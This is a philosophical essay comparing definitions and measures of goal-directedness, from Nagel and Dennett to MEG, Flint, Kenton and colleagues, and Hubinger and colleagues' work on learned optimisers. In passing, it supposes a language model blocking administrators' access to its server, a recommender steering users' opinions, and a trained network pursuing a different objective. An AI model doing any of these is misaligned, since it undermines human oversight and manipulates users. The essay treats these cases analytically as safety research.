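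Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation has two mice that move at the same time. Each can smell the cheese and see which way the other goes, so each mouse's decision depends on the other's. This creates a loop in the causal diagram, which MEG's definition doesn't allow. If the mice are competing, a mouse that sees its rival walk away from the cheese also has to work out whether the rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theorists have methods for such problems, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness computationally intractable to model.

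This seems too strong. If each mouse reacts to the other's previous move, every arrow in the diagram points forward in time and the loop disappears. An observer who knows how one mouse behaves can also treat that mouse as part of the other's surroundings and calculate the other's score in the usual way. That score may become inaccurate if the first mouse changes its strategy, and it doesn't show whether the two mice are working together.

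In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) study how agents work together, which they say earlier measures, including MEG, do not formally consider. They count a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single agent in the group's place correctly predicts what the group does, including after someone intervenes. In one example, a learning system has two parts. An *actor* chooses actions that a *critic* will rate highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part maximises the reward itself, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with one reward-maximising agent represents the pair correctly.

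They also simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much to pollute, and then changed the citizens' preferences. When each country adopted its median vote, a model that treated countries as agents had an error 88.6% lower than a prediction that pollution would stay at its original levels. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9.3% higher than that prediction's. This shows that groups of interacting agents can be treated formally, at least in small simulations. The method doesn't provide a MEG score for each mouse, and it still needs a rule against trivial goals, because Jørgensen and colleagues note that any variable counts as an agent if its utility may be constant.

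### Is any such measure objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system itself. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reaches a similar conclusion. It lists maximum entropy among the principles an observer might use to decide which goals are meaningful, and treats the choice of principle as arbitrary.

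Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures may still be useful if people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings. They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour develops when agents interact in realistic simulations, without first defining the agents' goals. But whoever runs a simulation also has to decide what to record and which patterns count as goal-directed, so this approach still depends on the observer's choices.

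A policy's MEG depends on the choice of variables, permitted utility functions and range of situations, but it isn't a matter of opinion. Two observers who make the same choices will calculate the same MEG. Speed similarly depends on a frame of reference without being subjective. The comparison is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but we can't work out a mouse's score for ending up on the left from its score for getting cheese.

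The choice of variables need not be arbitrary either, because it can come from the question someone wants to answer. Rajcic and Søgaard mention the worry that a language model might try to block administrators' access to the server it runs on. Engineers with that worry have a reason to choose administrators' access as the variable before they see anything the model does. A high score for that variable would show that the model's choices are far from random in their effect on access. Because MEG treats pursuit and avoidance alike, the engineers would also have to check whether the model was keeping administrators out or letting them in.

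## Does it help to change the surroundings and see whether the system adapts?

If a mouse always takes the third of eight doors, an observer can move the cheese to the fifth door and see what the mouse does. If it switches to the fifth door, habit is no longer a good explanation. A score such as MEG depends on the situations a system happens to get into, whereas an experimenter can choose situations in which rival goals would lead to different behaviour.

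### The same end by different routes

Several mid-twentieth-century philosophers, including Richard Braithwaite, Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel, hoped to define goal-directedness by this kind of behaviour. According to Okasha, Nagel considered two features essential. *Plasticity* means that a system can reach the same end by different routes and from different starting points. *Persistence* means that it keeps heading for that end despite disturbances, because changes inside it compensate for them. Nagel's example was the human body, which keeps the water content of the blood at about 90%. Plasticity still has supporters, such as Kodaj, who uses Braithwaite's 1947 version of it in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* to define teleology, the explanation of things by their ends.

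Changing the surroundings can separate goals that normally go together. Some freshwater plankton change their depth during the day, and the philosopher Larry Wright suggested that their goal is to keep the light around them constant. Experimenters can test this with lamps. Wright thought this behaviour gave the plankton a steady supply of oxygen, while Okasha thinks it more likely helps them avoid predators. Either way, the plankton respond mainly to the light, so a lamp could lead them to a depth where they get no benefit.

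But a marble in a bowl has the same two features. It rolls to the bottom from any point on the side, and does so again if someone nudges it. A pendulum also comes to rest hanging straight down, however far someone pulls it to one side. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* compares biologists' interest in persistence with the search for stability results in mechanics, which concern this sort of return to rest.

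Nagel tried to exclude the marble with a third condition, *orthogonality*, which he took from Sommerhoff. Okasha finds it somewhat obscure, but it is meant to rule out processes that simply follow from a physical law. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. In the bowl, the marble's distance from the bottom determines the force that pulls it back. In a heated room, the boiler could be on or off at any temperature, and its state depends on the temperature only because someone installed a thermostat.

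This assumes that the thermostat's wiring could have been different but the bowl's shape could not, which is hard to justify. A potter could have made the bowl with a bump in the middle, and the marble would then settle somewhere else. Once the wiring is in place, the thermostat obeys physical laws as strictly as the marble does. To apply the condition, we seem to have to decide first which parts of a system we may imagine changing.

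Okasha concludes that these definitions have arguably failed. He thinks none of them can exclude the marble, pick out a single goal for each process, and also explain how a system can have a goal it never reaches. A salmon may be heading for the stream where it hatched even if that stream has dried up. He adds that people often give up or change their minds, so persistence is not a reliable sign of a goal even in humans. He prefers a definition based on what happens inside the system. Plasticity and persistence can still be evidence of a goal, even if they don't define one.

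### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how successfully a system steers events. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), he ranks the possible outcomes by the system's preferences and counts how many are at least as good as the one it achieved:

power = −log₂ (number of outcomes at least as good / number of possible outcomes)

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which a system achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the system's optimisation power is −log₂(2/8), or 2 bits.

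The 2023 essay also replaces the count with a *default* probability, which is the chance of an equally good outcome if the system does nothing. If an unheated room would be within a degree of 20 on one winter day in 64 and one summer day in four, a thermostat that gets it there exerts 6 bits of power in winter and 2 in summer. One commenter objected to this dependence on the surroundings, since getting a taco is much harder in a desert than in Berkeley, and thought that finding the right default was essentially the whole problem.

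The formula also requires the observer to know what the system prefers. Yudkowsky imagines 30 coin tosses that produce a random-looking sequence, and asks how we know that no mind wanted exactly that sequence. A mind that did would have exerted 30 bits of power. He answers that specifying the sequence takes as many bits as it saves, so assuming such a mind doesn't shorten the description of what happened.

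A coin that always lands heads has a short description, but "it always lands heads" predicts the tosses as well as "it wants to land heads" does. Yudkowsky suggests that describing a system as an optimiser becomes worthwhile when we can disturb it so that its next steps are hard to predict, but can still predict where it will end up. For example, if we close a road, we may not know which streets a courier will take, but we can still expect the parcel to arrive. He adds that this depends on the observer, because a sufficiently powerful mind could predict the courier's brain mechanically.

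### The bottle cap and the liver

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) gives counterexamples to a family of definitions. Under these definitions, a system optimises a quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or acted randomly.

A cap screwed onto a bottle of water meets this condition. If an open bottle in a rucksack would keep its water in on only one day in 1,000, a cap that reliably keeps the water in exerts about 10 bits of optimisation power. But the cap is just a rigid object that someone designed for the purpose. Filan admits that Yudkowsky could reply that "a rigid object of this shape" is a simpler description than one that mentions a goal, but he is uneasy about relying on this, because a system could optimise badly in complicated ways and still be easy to predict from its source code.

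His second example is his own liver, which is too complicated for a short mechanical description. If it stopped working, he would soon earn nothing, and it is hard to think of anything else it could do that would make him richer. The liver therefore does extremely well as an optimiser of his bank balance, although nobody would say that is what it is doing.

The definition can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later recognised in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. Suppose a room has a second thermostat that takes over if the first one fails. Removing the first thermostat then makes no difference to the temperature, so the first thermostat fails the test, even if it alone has controlled the temperature so far.

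One commenter on Filan's essay imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, dedicated to staying on its bottle. An ordinary cap would stay on just as well in a rucksack, but only the superintelligent one would stay on when someone was trying hard to remove it. On this view, an observer should look at how a system performs in many different surroundings, including hostile ones.

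### Flint's basins

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, its *basin of attraction*, and keeps doing so despite disturbances.

One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting an estimate *x* to reduce (x² − 2)². Starting from 1, its first step takes the estimate to 1.004. If someone changes the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 2.916, and the program still arrives at about 1.41421. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash if someone interfered with them like this.

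Flint describes the basin as containing every number that the computer can store, but his program's basin is smaller. The program arrives at −1.41421 when it starts from −1, and its estimates swing between positive and negative numbers of ever greater size when it starts from 100. This error in the example doesn't undermine the definition, which allows any basin to have an edge.

| System | Does it optimise? | Flint's reason |
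|---|---|---|
| A ball in a valley | Yes, weakly | It rolls back if someone moves it, but a barrier would stop it |
| The ball with a robot that wants it at the bottom | Yes, more strongly | The robot can lift it over the barrier |
| A tree | Yes | It grows back after losing branches, or even its trunk |
| A satellite in orbit | No | A push leaves it in a different orbit |
| Moving billiard balls | No | Moving one ball changes where they stop |
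| A capped bottle of water | No | Water that gets out doesn't go back in |

The bottle also fails because its target is no smaller than its basin. The water starts inside and stays inside.

A system of this kind need not contain a separate agent. Flint treats builders and their materials as one system that tends to turn into a house, even if someone removes a few walls overnight. We can at least distinguish those builders from what they build, but we can't divide a tree into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised, because its DNA is in every cell and does nothing without the rest of the cell. For the same reason, Flint rejects the question of whether the liver optimises the bank balance. He compares it to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

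Flint doesn't posit anything behind the system's tendency to reach its target, which is close to Ryle's attitude to the ghost in the machine. The drawback is that he counts the ball as an optimising system, which Nagel wanted to avoid. Flint regards the difference between the ball and the robot as one of degree, and adds a measure called *retargetability*. A tiny change to the robot's memory would make it carry the ball to a different place, whereas no tiny change to the valley would send the ball there. Retargetability seems a better way to distinguish a marble from a thermostat than Nagel's third condition, because a small turn of the dial gives the thermostat a new target.

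Flint's definition excludes the simplest trivial targets. If we say that the billiard balls were heading for the exact positions in which they stopped, we can disprove it by moving one ball. But whether the table counts as an optimising system still depends on how we describe the target. Friction will eventually stop the balls after any small disturbance, so if the state of the system includes their speeds, "all the balls at rest" is a small target that they reach from a wide basin of starting states. Flint's claim that the table has no such tendency therefore holds only if we ignore the balls' speeds.

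### A mouse on ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A company would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to them. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt to a wider pipe, and a ball returns to the bottom of a valley whether or not anything depends on its being there.

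This test also gives a sensible result for Filan's liver. If employers started paying people for having jaundice, the liver would not change what it does, so it isn't optimising for money.

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands on the middle square of three and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 chance of the cheese, and choosing left gives it a 0.3 chance. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, a mouse that wants cheese should start choosing left. It should also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way.

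The mouse needs a chance to learn about each change, so the experimenter has to keep the new conditions for many trials. This gives the following procedure for finding agents.

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Give each one a *mechanism*, meaning the rule by which it depends on its causes. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be.
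2. Change one mechanism while holding all the others fixed except one. If the free one responds, draw an arrow to it from the mechanism that changed.
3. Call an arrow *terminal* if it passes two checks. The response must continue when the first variable no longer affects anything else, and it must stop when the responding variable no longer affects anything else.
4. A variable whose mechanism has a terminal arrow pointing to it is a decision. The variable at the other end of the arrow is an objective of that decision.

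The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese, so step 2 gives two arrows. If the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up, a mouse that wants cheese has no reason to respond to changes in the ice. The arrow from the ice is therefore not terminal, and the mouse's position is only a means. The arrow from the cheese passes the first check because getting the cheese doesn't affect anything else on the list. It passes the second if the mouse stops responding to the cheese's location when the experimenter carries the mouse to a random square regardless of its choice. In that case, the mouse's choice is a decision and getting the cheese is its objective.

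The first check separates means from ends, which MEG can't do, but only for the variables on the list. If the mouse wants cheese only to avoid being hungry tomorrow, and the list leaves out tomorrow's hunger, the procedure will label the cheese as an objective. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as a decision or an objective depends on which variables the observer includes.

The second check may be too strict. A hungry mouse might keep straining towards the cheese while the experimenter carries it away, even though its choice no longer makes any difference. The procedure would then remove the arrow and classify the mouse as having made no decision.

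Psychologists use similar tests on animals. Okasha describes two from Anthony Dickinson for telling goal-directed actions from habits. When a rat presses a lever for food, an experimenter can make the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, it is acting out of habit. In the second test, the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, and the rat must be able to learn this. Dickinson argues that rats pass both tests. Okasha thinks the second test is too demanding, because an animal might act on something like beliefs and desires without being able to learn which action causes which result.

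Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and objective under five assumptions. Two of these are that agents always respond to a change in the best possible way, and that the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any way. A real mouse may respond badly or not notice a change, and the procedure could then miss the mouse's goal. Shared objectives also cause a problem, because the procedure treats a person and a robot assistant as a single agent when both try to satisfy the person's preferences.

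### One choice, one bit

Kenton and colleagues object to Orseau and colleagues' approach on two grounds. First, it relies on a goal being shorter to describe than the behaviour it explains. This is impossible if a system makes only one choice between two options, because the choice takes one bit to describe and no description of a goal can be shorter. Second, it is based only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe could count as an agent because it happens to be ideal for stopping the water.

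The first objection is correct about a single choice under fixed conditions, but changing the conditions gives the experimenter more behaviour to describe. The table shows what three mice would do if one wanted cheese, one wanted to end up on the right and one simply always chose right.

| Chance of moving the way it chose | Chance the cheese is on the right | Wants cheese | Wants to end up on the right | Always chooses right |
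|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | Right | Right | Right |
| 75% | 10% | Left | Right | Right |
| 25% | 90% | Left | Left | Right |
| 25% | 10% | Right | Left | Right |

All three mice behave the same under the original conditions in the first row. Listing each mouse's choices takes 4 bits for the four rows, and would take 100 bits for 100 combinations of conditions. With that many, a short description can take fewer bits than the list. The experiment provides the behaviour and description length helps to choose between explanations of it, so the two approaches work better together than Kenton and colleagues' criticism suggests.

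### Do trivial goals survive?

Suppose an observer sees the first mouse choose right under the original conditions and says that it just wants to choose right. A mouse with this trivial goal wouldn't adapt, so the observer's claim is refuted when the cheese moves and the mouse chooses left. A trivial goal fits the rock perfectly because the rock never adapts, but Kenton and colleagues don't count the rock as an agent. On their definition, then, the claim that a system is an agent can be false.

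An observer who waits until the experiment is over can still assign a trivial goal. "It wants to choose right, left, left and right under these four conditions" fits the first mouse in every row. Like any trivial goal, it does not predict what the mouse will do under a fifth condition unless the observer already knows the mouse's policy for that condition.

A mechanical rule is a more serious rival. The first mouse's choices also fit the rule "choose right if both chances are above one half or both are below it, and left otherwise", which is short and predicts choices in new conditions without referring to a goal. Adaptation shows that the mouse's choices depend on their consequences, but not that a description with a goal is better than every description without one.

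Adaptation doesn't solve the sign-reversal problem either. A mouse that wanted to avoid cheese, but always chose the worst way to do it, would make the same choices as the first mouse in all four rows. Kenton and colleagues rule this out by assuming that agents choose well. Without that assumption, the procedure shows that the mouse's choices concern the cheese, but not whether the mouse wants it.

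The observer also has to decide what counts as a change of policy. A thermostat could check every morning whether "on" warms or cools the room, and reverse its rule if someone has replaced the heater with a cooler. It seems to adapt its policy to the effects of its actions, so it is an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But we could also treat the result of the morning check as one more input, in which case the thermostat has followed the same rule all along. Keeping each change in place for many trials makes it easier to tell a new policy from a response to a new input when a mouse learns slowly, but a fast learner can adapt within a single trial.

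The range of experiments matters too. Okasha describes *Portia* spiders, which hunt by making long detours and appear to plan the route in advance. Experiments show that they follow a rule of thumb based on whether they can see horizontal lines. An observer who tested them only on new routes where the rule worked would conclude that they were planning.

### Adaptation during selection and adaptation now

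If someone replaces an ordinary thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on whenever the room is too cold. Kenton and colleagues therefore say that the thermostat is not an agent. They say that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. They say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. A trained policy that no longer learns generally won't adapt, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

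By the same reasoning, a rock that fell into a pipe is not an agent, but the rock and a plumber who chose it for its size together form one. One commenter similarly pointed out that optimisers produced both the bottle cap and the liver in Filan's examples. Filan agreed that this was important, but replied that the commenter's definition would also make his liver the product of something that optimises his income. A system's history helps to identify its goal only if we can say what the selection process was responding to.

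Kenton and colleagues think that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, and that the relevant notion of agency should often include that process. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* raised a consequence of this view by asking whether gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, would be an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition. Another commenter accepted that it would, but thought this was far from what people usually mean by "agent".

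The two kinds of adaptation lead to different predictions. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees that eat eggs laid by other workers. Biologists sometimes say that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, which describes why the behaviour evolved. In Okasha's view, the bee doesn't literally want anything and is only responding to its hormones. If eating the eggs stopped helping the queen's offspring, natural selection might change the behaviour over many generations, but today's bees would go on eating eggs.

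Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal that a system that recommends content should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of its users, rather than for actual clicks. The researchers who proposed this hoped it would remove the system's incentive to change people's opinions. But if the designers fit the model to data about past users, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations will change the predictions, and so the policy that training produces. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on the users. The system adapts when the designers collect new data and retrain it, so a test on the finished system alone could miss the adaptation.

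To predict how a finished system will behave in new surroundings, we should test whether it adapts now. It may still adapt after its training ends, because training can produce a policy that uses new information. For example, a language model whose weights no longer change may press a different button if told in its instructions that someone has swapped the two buttons.

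## Is a goal in the system or in the description of it?

A language model that reads that two buttons have been swapped, and then presses the other one, behaves as if it wants what the button does. People who agree on this can still disagree about what it would take for the model to have a goal. Realists hold that a goal must be a state inside the system that causes the behaviour. Others hold that goals exist only in an observer's description, which is close to Rajcic and Søgaard's view of goal-directedness scores. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) defends a position between the two.

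### Two observers and a noisy pattern

Dennett starts with a picture of ten rows of ninety dots. A program prints each row as ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produces five black bars. Random noise then gives some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If 1% of the dots are wrong, describing the bars takes a few bits and listing the exceptions takes about 73 more. If 25% are wrong, the exceptions take about 730 bits, and if half are wrong, mentioning the bars saves nothing. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it permits a description shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds it. Calling the picture "D" doesn't count as a short description, because a language with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots would need names about 900 bits long.

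Suppose that two observers, Jones and Brown, bet on the colour of the next dot. Jones expects the bars to continue and allows for one prediction in three to be wrong. Brown has found a complicated regularity in what Jones treats as noise, so he allows for only one in twenty. Brown might call Jones's pattern a mere appearance, but Jones can reply that his method takes less work, so he makes more bets and gets just as rich. Dennett thinks that both patterns are real, and that the choice between them depends on how much money errors lose and how much work the calculations take.

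Two descriptions of a person can conflict more deeply. Jones and Brown now attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. They usually make the same predictions, but sometimes one expects her to order steak when the other expects lobster, and each is right some of the time. Dennett holds that if neither could learn anything from these successes and failures that would improve their predictions, no deeper fact determines which beliefs and desires are really hers. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because rival interpretations can lead to different predictions.

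In earlier work he described two people who agree exactly about what a machine will do but disagree about which program it is running, and therefore about which of its outputs are errors. He thinks there is no answer to which program it really is. Armstrong and Mindermann's pairs of planners and rewards create the same situation for goals, though in that case someone who wants to help still needs an answer.

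Dennett's criterion applies to patterns in general, so it doesn't distinguish goals from other patterns. In the maze, "always go up" describes a real pattern without naming a goal. According to James McAllister, Dennett also proposed *projectability* as a mark of real patterns, meaning roughly that they extend to new cases. This counts against goals that an observer puts together after the experiment, but "always go up" extends to new cases too.

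Dennett's example of a chess player in the Game of Life is better evidence that a goal can be real without being an extra part. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on, and any other cell goes off. This rule determines everything that happens, and every cell is visible, so nothing hidden can be steering the grid. Mathematicians have shown that a suitable arrangement of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, and such a computer could play chess. An observer who recognised the arrangement could predict its next move by looking for a good chess move, instead of following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps.

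### Does a goal need a place inside?

The philosopher Jerry Fodor, a realist, held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains sentence-like structures that correspond to them. On his view, the pattern in people's behaviour is like the noisy bars, which look regular because the program first printed perfect bars.

Dennett replies with a second set of pictures, made by a program that starts with a blur in which black dots are denser around five columns. The program repeatedly picks a narrow vertical window three dots high and gives all three dots the colour that most of them have. Fairly sharp bars appear, although the program never printed one. A clear pattern in behaviour may similarly result from many small processes, none of which contains the pattern. A bird's wing has a shape that suits the principles of aerodynamics without containing a statement of them.

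A realist may object that a pattern can't cause anything. Dennett answers that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this kind has found a cause. A restaurant sign reading "Free Lunch" will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and we can predict this better from what people will believe when they read it than from its colour or lettering. The example shows that explanations in terms of belief can pass experimental tests, since we could change the sign and see who comes in. But a realist can accept this and still ask what in New Yorkers' brains makes them respond to the words.

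Other philosophers took more extreme positions. Paul Churchland expected neuroscience to find a pattern so much better that people would stop thinking that beliefs exist. Richard Rorty thought the pattern existed only in the observer's mind. Dennett objected that Rorty then can't distinguish attributing beliefs from astrology, even though nobody has ever got rich by betting on astrological patterns, "but only by selling the patterns to others."

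### A rock that runs every program

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In 1988, Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every *finite-state automaton*, which is a list of states with a rule for which state follows which. If he was right, saying that a brain runs a certain program would be as empty as saying that it maximises something.

1. Take a rock from 12:00 to 12:07. Its complete physical state never repeats exactly, because radiation from outside keeps changing it.
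2. Divide the period into seven minutes, and let s₁ be the set of physical states the rock is in during the first minute, s₂ the set for the second, and so on. These sets don't overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, such as one that alternates between states A and B.
4. Say that the rock is in A whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and in B whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.

The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the automaton should. The same method works for any automaton that receives no inputs.

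In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) similarly claimed that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that Putnam's rock matches only one run of the automaton. To implement the automaton, the rock would have to make the right transition whenever it was in a given state, however it got there. Putnam's proof doesn't show that B would still have followed A if someone had kicked the rock at 12:03. The automaton may also have a rule that C leads to D, although C never comes up in this run. The rock must then have a state that corresponds to C, and it would have to go from that state to D if it were ever in it.

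Chalmers found that it is easier than it seems for a system to get an automaton's unrealised transitions right, meaning those the automaton would have made from a different starting point. Suppose a system contains a clock, which runs reliably through a series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. Each dial setting gives a new series of states, which an observer can match to the automaton's run from a different starting point. The system therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

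Taking inputs into account does not always settle which automaton a system implements. If a system has a dial and keeps a record of every input, it implements every automaton that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Such a system that always outputs 0 would therefore implement a program that works out whether each input number is prime and outputs 0 either way.

To fix this, Chalmers divides the automaton's state into several parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and each region must change as the rules require, whatever the other regions are doing. A false implementation can then succeed only if every part records the past of every other part. With three parts, such a system would triple in size at each step, which no wall does, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large. Chalmers admits that such systems remain logically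 possible, and thinks his definition needs a further condition to exclude them.

Searle himself expected that a tighter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. His deeper objection is that physics alone doesn't make a voltage a 1 or a 0, and someone has to treat it as one. Chalmers accepts that an observer can choose among several computational descriptions of a system, but says each description is objectively accurate or inaccurate.

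### How far the reply carries over to goals

Putnam's way of grouping the rock's states resembles a utility function that gives 1 to the history that actually occurs. Both fit a single run, which the observer has to know first. Chalmers's reply works well here, because a goal should also imply something about situations that don't arise. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002), a rejoinder to Chalmers, argues only that over a limited time every open system goes through the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on one run. This result is weaker than Putnam's, and even if it is enough for Bishop's purposes, it isn't enough to identify a goal.

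The reply fails against the reward for following π, because that reward also correctly predicts what the system would do in cases that never arise. Chalmers's example of a clock and dial shows a similar problem for computation. If the observer can define the states freely, a system can satisfy every condition about what it would do in other circumstances without this showing that the computation is in the system rather than in the description.

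We could then copy his requirement about parts and say that a system has a goal only if one part stores the goal and another part turns it into behaviour. Changing only the stored goal would have to change the behaviour in the way the new goal implies. A thermostat with a dial largely meets this requirement, but a marble in a bowl fails because no part of it stores the aim of reaching the bottom. Most trivial goals fail too, because they exist only in the observer's description. But this requirement makes "it has a goal" a claim about the mechanism, so behaviour can only be evidence for it.

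The requirement also doesn't determine what the goal is about. An automaton's states are purely formal, so a system can implement one whether a stored number stands for a temperature, a water level or nothing at all. Searle observes that people define thermostats, unlike computers, by their physical effects. This suggests that looking at what the device controls could settle what its goal is about. But then whether 20 is a target for temperature depends on the device's effects on the world as well as its internal structure.

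Sign reversal also remains possible, unless the observer adopts the rule that a system's goal is whatever its mechanism selects for. A part that picks the option with the lowest score is physically identical to one that picks the option with the highest negated score.

### A table that answers everything

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) uses an imaginary machine to argue that no pattern of behaviour guarantees intelligence, and realists can appeal to the same machine. Programmers list every conversation that someone could type in an hour, keeping only those in which one party's replies all make sense. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations on the list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the interrogator replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences,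 and so on.

The machine can respond sensibly to anything for an hour, yet Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster. All the intelligence it displays belongs to the programmers. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. We can't judge the man's own ability from his moves, even though they are brilliant.

Block estimates that the list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He argues that the machine need only be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. Someone could amend the definition to say that an intelligent system must avoid such an explosion in size. Block answers that this is a condition on what happens inside the system, so anyone who adds it concedes his point.

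A smaller lookup table raises the same question about goals. Suppose a programmer works out the best move towards the target from each of the 10,000 cells in the large maze and stores the moves in a table. A system that looks them up will behave exactly like one that plans the route. A realist can say that only the planning system is seeking the target, and that the table records what the programmer was seeking. On Dennett's criterion, both systems show the same real pattern because they behave the same way.

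Block's argument seems stronger for intelligence than for goals. Intelligence involves working out what to do, and the table doesn't work anything out. It is less clear that pursuing a goal requires working out what to do. A perfect table for chess would beat every human player, and its opponents would be wise to treat it as trying to win.

Behaviour can still be good evidence of what is inside a system, because a real lookup table can hold only so many entries. A table for every combination of 100 yes-or-no conditions would need about 10³⁰. If a tester picks a few thousand combinations at random and the system responds suitably to nearly all of them, it is almost certainly not using such a table. It might still be following a short mechanical rule, like the one that fits the cheese-seeking mouse on ice.

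### Optimisation as internal search

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its structure, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. They needed to distinguish systems that optimise from those that merely result from optimisation, because they were concerned that training, which is itself a search for good settings of a neural network, might produce a network that runs its own search, with a different objective. Their definition excludes a bottle cap, which was optimised by its designers but does no searching itself.

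Under this definition, the two descriptions of the thermostat apply to different machines. An ordinary thermostat follows its rule, whereas another device could predict the result of each output, score the results and choose the output with the better score. Only the second would be an optimiser, even though both might produce the same log.

One difficulty with defining optimisers by search is that a system can pursue an end without searching. AlphaGo's policy network turns a position directly into a move, and an experienced tennis player returns a serve without comparing alternatives. Suppose one program finds the value of *x* that minimises x² − 6x by trying every whole number from 0 to 10, and returns 3. A second program divides 6 by 2, because halving the number in front of *x* always gives the answer for expressions of this form. The second program compares no alternatives, but it achieves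 the same end with less work. A definition that requires search counts only the first program as an optimiser.

It is also unclear when a representation is explicit. The first program contains a formula for scoring each number, while the second contains only the number 6 and an instruction to halve it. Someone who knows the algebra could recover the objective from the second program, but it isn't written there. Researchers disagree even more about what would count as explicit in a neural network, whose parts have no labels.

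An experimenter could test for a representation by changing it. If we replace the 6 with an 8, both programs will answer 4, as the new objective requires. But under this test, explicitness is a matter of degree. In the large maze, changing one number sends the planner to a new target. Redirecting the table to a cell 20 steps from the old target means changing about 20 entries, one for nearly every cell on the route between them. The table is harder to redirect, but it can be done, and Hubinger and colleagues' definition doesn't specify how hard redirection can be before an objective no longer counts as explicitly represented.

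A system can also satisfy the definition if someone builds in a trivial goal. An engineer could rewrite the program of Shah's twitching robot so that, at each step, it considers every possible movement, gives 1 to the next movement on a stored list and 0 to all the others, and makes the movement with the highest score. The program searches and explicitly represents its objective, so it is an optimiser. Yet the robot twitches as it might have done before and is no more dangerous. To exclude it, the definition would also have to limit the objective's subject or length.

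### The case for a behavioural definition

Adam Shimi argues against structural definitions in *Goal-directedness is behavioral, not structural* (2020). He starts from the questions that make goal-directedness matter for AI safety, such as whether less goal-directed systems would be safer and whether they could compete with more goal-directed ones. Safety and competitiveness depend on what a system does, so two systems that behaved identically in every possible environment would be equal in both. A concept useful for predicting these properties should therefore treat the two systems alike, even if one contained a giant table and the other a little man who made the decisions.

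Shimi still thinks internal structure is useful, because nobody can observe a system's behaviour in every environment and its code is often all we have to work from. In his view, the definition of goal-directedness should depend only on a system's complete behaviour, but calculating it will usually require looking inside the system.

This is a good reason not to define danger in terms of search. But even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour doesn't rule out trivial goals or avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, so Shimi's position still needs a criterion for which behaviours are goal-directed, and towards what.

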